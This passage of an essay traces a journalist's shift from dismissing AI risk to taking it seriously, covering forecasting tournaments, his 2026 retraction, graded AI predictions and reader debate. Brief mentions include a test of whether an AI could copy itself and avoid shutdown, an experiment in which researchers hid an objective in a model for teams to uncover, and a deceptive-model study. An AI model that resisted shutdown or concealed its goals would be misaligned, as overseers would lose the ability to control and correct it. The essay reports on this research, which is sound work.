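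He did offer one reason for hope, from *Why Not Kill Them All?*, a book about why genocide is not more common. It argues that mass killing has serious drawbacks even for a ruthless ruler, and that bargaining is often easier. Perhaps a powerful AI would also find it easier to bargain with people than to destroy them. Greenberg objected that this depends on how evenly matched the two sides are, since nobody needs to bargain with ants. Matthews accepted that a superintelligence would be unlike anything in history, but he still preferred imperfect historical comparisons to a theory no one could check. He thought the origins of drug and nuclear regulation were worth studying for the same reason. Greenberg's objection seems stronger than the book's argument for a machine far more capable than people, but the argument may hold for weaker systems that still depend on human workers and power stations.

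By this time Matthews called effective altruists "we". He was glad that Anthropic planned to let a trust with no financial stake choose a majority of its board, because ordinary corporate incentives did not fit "the goal of avoiding extinction". But he worried that the initial trustees were all effective altruists, who are "sometimes wrong". He also liked the idea of a windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of any enormous profits. In principle he preferred that governments tax the money, but they spend very little of their budgets abroad, and he could imagine a company sending it to poor households in sub-Saharan Africa.

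### Why the two sides could not agree

In March 2024, *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (Matthews, 2024) described a Forecasting Research Institute study that tried to settle the argument by having people with sharply opposed views talk to each other. The institute had recruited 22 participants in spring 2023, 11 of them sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions on many subjects. The concerned participants were specialists whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and the wider effective altruism community.

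They spent eight weeks reading, debating and estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years left either fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy. Matthews summarised the definition as "extinction or, at best, hell on earth".

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
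|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 11 concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small shift in the concerned group's estimates. Six members lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The institute found little sign that the participants had misunderstood each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought there was roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

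Participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it did, the sceptics would worry more, and if it did not, the concerned group would worry less. But averaging over both outcomes, the institute expected the answer to shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

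Much of the remaining disagreement came from the groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected people to be in a similar position once machines were much more intelligent. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were far closer, with the sceptics putting the chance of some very bad outcome from AI at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent.

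Matthews concluded that the disagreement did not come from differences in access to information, because so much new information would then have changed more minds. That is reasonable for these 22 people, but the institute had picked them because they disagreed strongly, and people with less settled views might have moved further. He did not say which group was right, and his own views overlapped with both. He had told Greenberg, as a sceptic would, that theories of superintelligence were impossible to validate, but he also wrote that the harms of existing AI, such as racial bias and fake news clips, "obviously pale in comparison" with losing control of AI and everyone dying.

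### 2025

Matthews's Vox author page lists two AI articles from the first half of 2025, *Why humans are still much better than AI at forecasting the future* and *The right refuses to take AI seriously*. The second article's subtitle accused Republicans of "gutting the safety net as job-killing mass automation looms". In the 2023 podcast he had been wary of such predictions, recalling a well-known 2013 study of jobs at risk from automation, very few of which had disappeared in the following decade. An editor may have written the subtitle, but the article fits Matthews's older interest in poverty because it concerns workers who would need help if machines took their jobs.

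In September 2025 he returned to forecasting with *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress*. He began with two people he trusted who had changed their minds in opposite directions. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of general intelligence in machines, now expected human-level AI sooner than before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had become more pessimistic through his own reporting, because AI models could not learn on the job as people do. (In November 2026 Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind again and now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.) Matthews said he knew less than either of them and asked how someone in his position could tell who was right.

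He looked for an answer in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute had begun in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. With 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, it was much larger than the study he had covered in 2024. The participants forecast distant catastrophes and events due within a few years, and the institute rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that after four months of discussion, "neither side materially moved the other's views". The experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*.

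By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

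The more worried group had therefore been less wrong about the speed of AI, but that does not make it right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about the long run than inaccurate ones. A simple rule of predicting no change did better than the typical individual forecaster. That rule would have failed on AI, and Matthews had relied on something like it in 2015, when he doubted that human-level AI was possible. In 2025 he was asking how soon it would arrive, but he still had no reliable way to judge how dangerous it would be.

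## The 2026 retraction, its reasons and the response

Roush (2025) reported on 28 October 2025 that Matthews was leaving Vox for Open Philanthropy. Matthews started in December, just after the organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving. He works on grants for its Abundance and Growth Fund, not on its AI-safety programme. He published his retraction on his Substack newsletter and, on 15 April 2026, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

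Coefficient Giving is a leading funder of AI-safety research, so Matthews had joined an organisation with a stake in the view he now endorsed. He told readers that it was "my now-employer". He also thanked Max Nadeau, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel for comments on a draft, but did not say where they worked. The job can't explain the whole change, since he was already writing about the "very real risks" of AI in 2023, but it may have made him more willing to say openly that he had been wrong.

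### What he took back

Matthews wrote that in 2015 he had not taken a "then-nonexistent technology remotely seriously enough". The people he had met were all open to the idea that AI would probably improve quickly and might transform society, and that helping people adapt would then be among the most important things anyone could do with a career. "I was wrong to dismiss it", he wrote. He did not think his mistake was failing to adopt a particular estimate of the danger, because those people disagreed about that and still do.

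Someone could accept all of that and still think extinction very unlikely. Matthews gave no probability of catastrophe, and he did not revisit the wizard, the value of a donation to MIRI or the money that might have gone to the poor.

Matthews was impressed by what three people he met at the conference had gone on to do. Chris Olah "more or less founded" mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal parts of neural networks to explain how they work, and went on to co-found Anthropic. Amanda Askell is responsible for the personality of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which Matthews called perhaps the most interesting centre of technical safety work outside the big AI companies. Askell and Shlegeris were not yet working full-time on AI safety in 2015. Matthews had thought devoting a career to AI was a bad bet, but wrote that it had turned out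 better than he could have imagined.

### Why he had dismissed it

In 2015 Matthews expected mainstream institutions to react to any serious danger. He thought computer scientists would publish joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would prepare for a shock. "None of that was happening", he recalled. This is a little unfair to the computer scientists. Although they had not warned the public as climate scientists had, Russell had already drafted his open letter, and the forecasts Carey cited showed that many AI researchers thought human-level AI could well arrive within a few decades.

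The more likely institutions are to speak up about a real danger, the more their silence should count as evidence against it. Say someone initially gives a danger a 20 percent chance of being real. If institutions would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time for a real danger and 10 percent of the time for a false one, their silence should lower that estimate to about 3 percent. If they would raise it only 20 percent of the time for a real danger, and still 10 percent of the time for a false one, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent.

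Matthews had in effect treated institutions' silence about AI risk as reassurance. But most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning would go, and businesses were badly unprepared for rapid change when COVID arrived. He concluded that such institutions are worse at prediction than he had thought, or have less reason to try. That is a good reason to stop being reassured by their silence, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, because institutions that forecast badly also stay silent about dangers that don't exist.

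He also admitted to a bias against "anything reeking of 'futurism'". He had liked to think of himself as a "grumpy empiricist", who could think about self-driving cars because companies were already testing them, but not about a machine that could outsmart a person. The bias had some justification. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu recalls examining the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, in 2022 and finding both the predictions and the reasoning generally wrong. However, Luu was not an AI sceptic, and had written in 2015 that people underestimated AI's ability to take over human jobs.

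In the summer of 2015, the case for transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) rested largely on abstract reasoning and extrapolation. Matthews thought then that this was an unreliable way to predict the future. He still considers the method "fraught with difficulties" and cites the Extropians, technological optimists whose forecasts often went badly wrong, but he wrote that it worked "shockingly well" for AI.

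One success and one failure are too few to show how often the method works. Even for AI, its results were uneven. Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster Matthews usually deferred to, once built a long-range model of when transformative AI would arrive. Scott Alexander later concluded that her model and a related one by Tom Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing each dollar would buy, but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. A commenter quoted his assessment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

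### The forecasters he now trusts

Matthews wrote that the most important change was that he now had "much, much more" trust in the people who had predicted transformative AI. His main examples were Cotra and Peter Wildeford, another forecaster from the same circles, whose predictions for 2025 he called "very, very accurate".

Both had taken part in a survey to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* ranks Cotra third and Wildeford fourteenth of 421 participants. The median forecasts were also fairly accurate.

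| What participants forecast | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard maths problems solved (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems fixed (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking-contest tasks solved (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks completed (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
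| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Matthews wrote that Cotra and Wildeford's main mistake was expecting AI companies to earn much less than they did. Cotra judged her own forecasts more harshly. She had predicted about $17 billion in revenue and had also expected too much progress on almost every test except FrontierMath.

Matthews told Greenberg in 2023 that he deferred to Cotra, so he did not choose her only after seeing her score. That makes her third place among 421 entrants much better evidence than a stranger's high rank would be. Someone has to come third in any contest, and picking out people who turned out to be right can make a group look wiser than it is. Matthews and Cotra are connected through Open Philanthropy, where she used to lead technical AI-safety work, according to the AI Prophecy Index (2025).

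The survey gives less support to trusting the whole community. The organisers recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the survey can't show whether these people forecast better than outsiders. Participants who expected such machines by 2030 scored no better on the AI tests than those who expected them later. The tournament Matthews had covered in 2025 supports him better, because the more worried experts in it underestimated AI progress by less than the superforecasters did.

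The three people he met at the conference are a weaker sample. He wrote that he didn't remember everyone he had talked to, and the people he did remember became prominent. Other attendees may have made the same bet but gone unmentioned because they achieved little.

Later forecasts from the same circles were wrong in both directions. The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were too cautious. She wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March, her January estimate of how long a software task AI could handle looked too low. She had also predicted that AI probably couldn't produce a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal that year, but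 within months AI had proved dozens of theorems.

### Aschenbrenner's half a trillion dollars

Matthews's other example was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in which he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2027. He then turned the essay into an investment strategy. His hedge fund was managing more than $1.5 billion by March 2026, according to Sharon Goldman's *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (2026).

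Matthews wrote that Aschenbrenner had projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and that the world was on track for $650–700 billion. The original table, in section *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* of Situational Awareness, puts worldwide AI investment in 2026 at about $500 billion. Aschenbrenner started from about $150 billion in 2024, assumed the total would roughly double every year and called the result a "rough back-of-the-envelope calculation".

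The $650–700 billion figure is close to what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had said they would spend on buildings and equipment of all kinds, which is probably what it measures. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts those plans at more than $640 billion in January and $720–740 billion by October. Adding SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These totals include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out what everyone else spends on AI.

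A fairer comparison uses Goldman Sachs's estimate of about $1 trillion in worldwide AI investment in 2026. That is double Aschenbrenner's forecast and implies growth of about 2.6 times a year from his 2024 figure. He had expected the total to pass $1 trillion in 2027. As Matthews points out, the forecast sounded wild and was still too low, but it was not very accurate.

Matthews also wrote that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions had come true, and linked in support to *How did Leopold do* (Harris, 2026), a review that used the chatbot Claude to check the essay's main claims against the evidence available in March 2026. The results were favourable on investment, algorithms and test scores. But Aschenbrenner had expected stronger action from governments by then, and had underestimated how well open-source models would do. He had also predicted that a big technology company would be earning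 AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure Claude found was $60 billion. One reader objected in the comments that missing by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was hardly a failure.

The score depends heavily on which predictions you count. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that eight concrete forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true by May, while eight others had failed. The failed forecasts included a voluntary merger of the AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies. In *Situational Awareness*, Edison (2026) graded eight predictions in June and counted three on track, one clearly wrong and four still open or too early to judge.

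Heavy spending doesn't show that the spenders are right, either. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors feared that the technology firms were spending too much. A commenter under *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* raised a similar doubt about revenue, asking whether narrow AI couldn't make a lot of money too. The theorems that overtook Cotra's forecast are better evidence of what AI can do than these dollar figures.

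### From progress to danger

Matthews still doubts some of what these people predict. His default response to forecasts of 30 percent annual economic growth, which would double the economy in less than three years, is still "extreme skepticism", though in 2015 it would have been "outright dismissal". Economists disagree widely about this. Wachter and Wachter contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over a decade with Dario Amodei's vision of AI compressing decades of scientific progress into years. Matthews also doubts that AI will be directing robot factories in the desert soon.

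Matthews wants to listen to arguments that predict sudden mass unemployment or self-improving AI, even when he expects them to be wrong. He takes this attitude from the writer Keith Gessen's remark that you could call Edward Keenan, a historian of Russia, crazy, but nobody would dare call him a fool. Keenan argued that the collectivisation of farming, which began in 1928, mattered far more than the Bolshevik Revolution.

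This seems a sensible response to people who foresaw how important AI would become, but it doesn't show that they are right about the danger. Someone can predict test scores and spending accurately and still be wrong about whether advanced AI will pursue harmful goals, or whether people could stop it if it did. The answers depend partly on how governments and companies behave, and Aschenbrenner's forecasts were least accurate on politics. In the tournament Matthews had covered, participants' accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were.

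The 2025 survey's closest test of forecasts of danger was its question about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median participant gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high. Epoch AI judged that a model had met the standard for a high rating by the end of the year, because it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. Many participants were worried about AI, yet the group still underestimated this danger. But the question was about misuse by people, so the result is little evidence about whether anyone will lose control of a machine. Cotra put the chance of an irrecoverable loss of control by the end of 2026 at 0.5 percent, and thought it most likely that "nothing too crazy" would happen that year.

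### How readers replied

Some readers questioned whether the people who had been right about AI had achieved anything. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a long-time sceptic about AI-safety work, doubted that they had made anyone safer. The commenter argued that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier, and that companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because customers don't want to buy a black box. Askell's work on Claude, the commenter added, might only be putting "a nice and brittle mask on the beast", and the movement might have done more good if it had stuck to providing malaria nets and helping caged hens. Another reader, who had once thought AI a "nothingburger", replied that just accepting that these people had been right about AI's trajectory was "a huge update". This reader was inclined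 to agree with Matthews even if they had done nothing about the risk.

One person replied that malaria nets look much less valuable if AI kills everyone within a few years. Someone else objected that a net lasts only about three years, so the world doesn't need to last much longer for it to work. But the usual estimates of a net's benefits are based on the child it protects living a full life and earning more for about forty years. The sceptic answered that nets remain worthwhile in any future between extinction and sudden universal wealth, which seemed the most likely kind.

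Readers also argued about interpretability. One cited an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and a fourth that could only ask it questions failed. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, which is easy and doesn't show that you can cure a patient. To test whether companies would have done such research anyway, the same reader compared how often other researchers cited each company's interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked ahead of OpenAI and far ahead of the rest, roughly in line with an outside rating of their safety efforts. If customer demand alone explained the research, the differences should have been smaller. The reader admitted that the search behind the comparison was crude.

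A commenter who had begun in global health defended the movement more broadly, saying it had helped staff government AI-safety institutes and independent evaluators such as METR, and had trained many of the people who now work on AI risk. Another reader pointed out that these are means to an end, and that the sceptic had asked whether they reduced the danger. The commenter agreed, but said AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show whether the movement's work has reduced the danger.

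A further defence addressed Matthews's original concern for the poor. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which one commenter put at roughly $37.8 billion at the valuations of the time, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Most of the founders had been deeply involved in effective altruism or the related rationalist community, which may be why they took AI seriously early enough to start the company. The commenter thought it reasonable to expect a substantial share of the money to go to causes other than AI, such as global health, if the company did not collapse first.

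One reader argued that if Matthews now trusted people who had sounded strange in 2015, he should also trust those who think AI systems might be conscious. But Matthews trusted the first group for its record of predictions about AI progress, and nobody has a comparable record on machine consciousness. At most, the comparison supports hearing these people out, which he already recommends.

The harshest response came from henryaj, who agreed that Matthews had been wrong but argued that the effective altruists who had been right about AI may have made things worse. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both early effective altruists, helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, which Evan Hubinger had planned to use on his deceptive model. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned raw language models into useful products. Other effective altruists worked out early how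 predictably models improve as they get bigger, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. henryaj also cited the journalist Karen Hao's account that Amodei, then at OpenAI, insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for the successor to GPT-2, while many colleagues doubted it would work.

The physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb, at first kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only once he believed that Germany was building one. In henryaj's view, the people worried about AI skipped this period of secrecy and started a race when it wasn't obvious that anyone else wanted to compete.

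henryaj conceded that all this might have happened without them. Hao's account makes it plausible that Amodei brought one large model forward, but not that nobody else would have built it a year or two later. Still, anyone who gives the movement credit for the Anthropic founders' billions has to count the founders' part in speeding up AI as well, since the money comes from selling it. In his retraction, Matthews neither withdrew nor mentioned his own earlier suspicion that work on AI risk might backfire.
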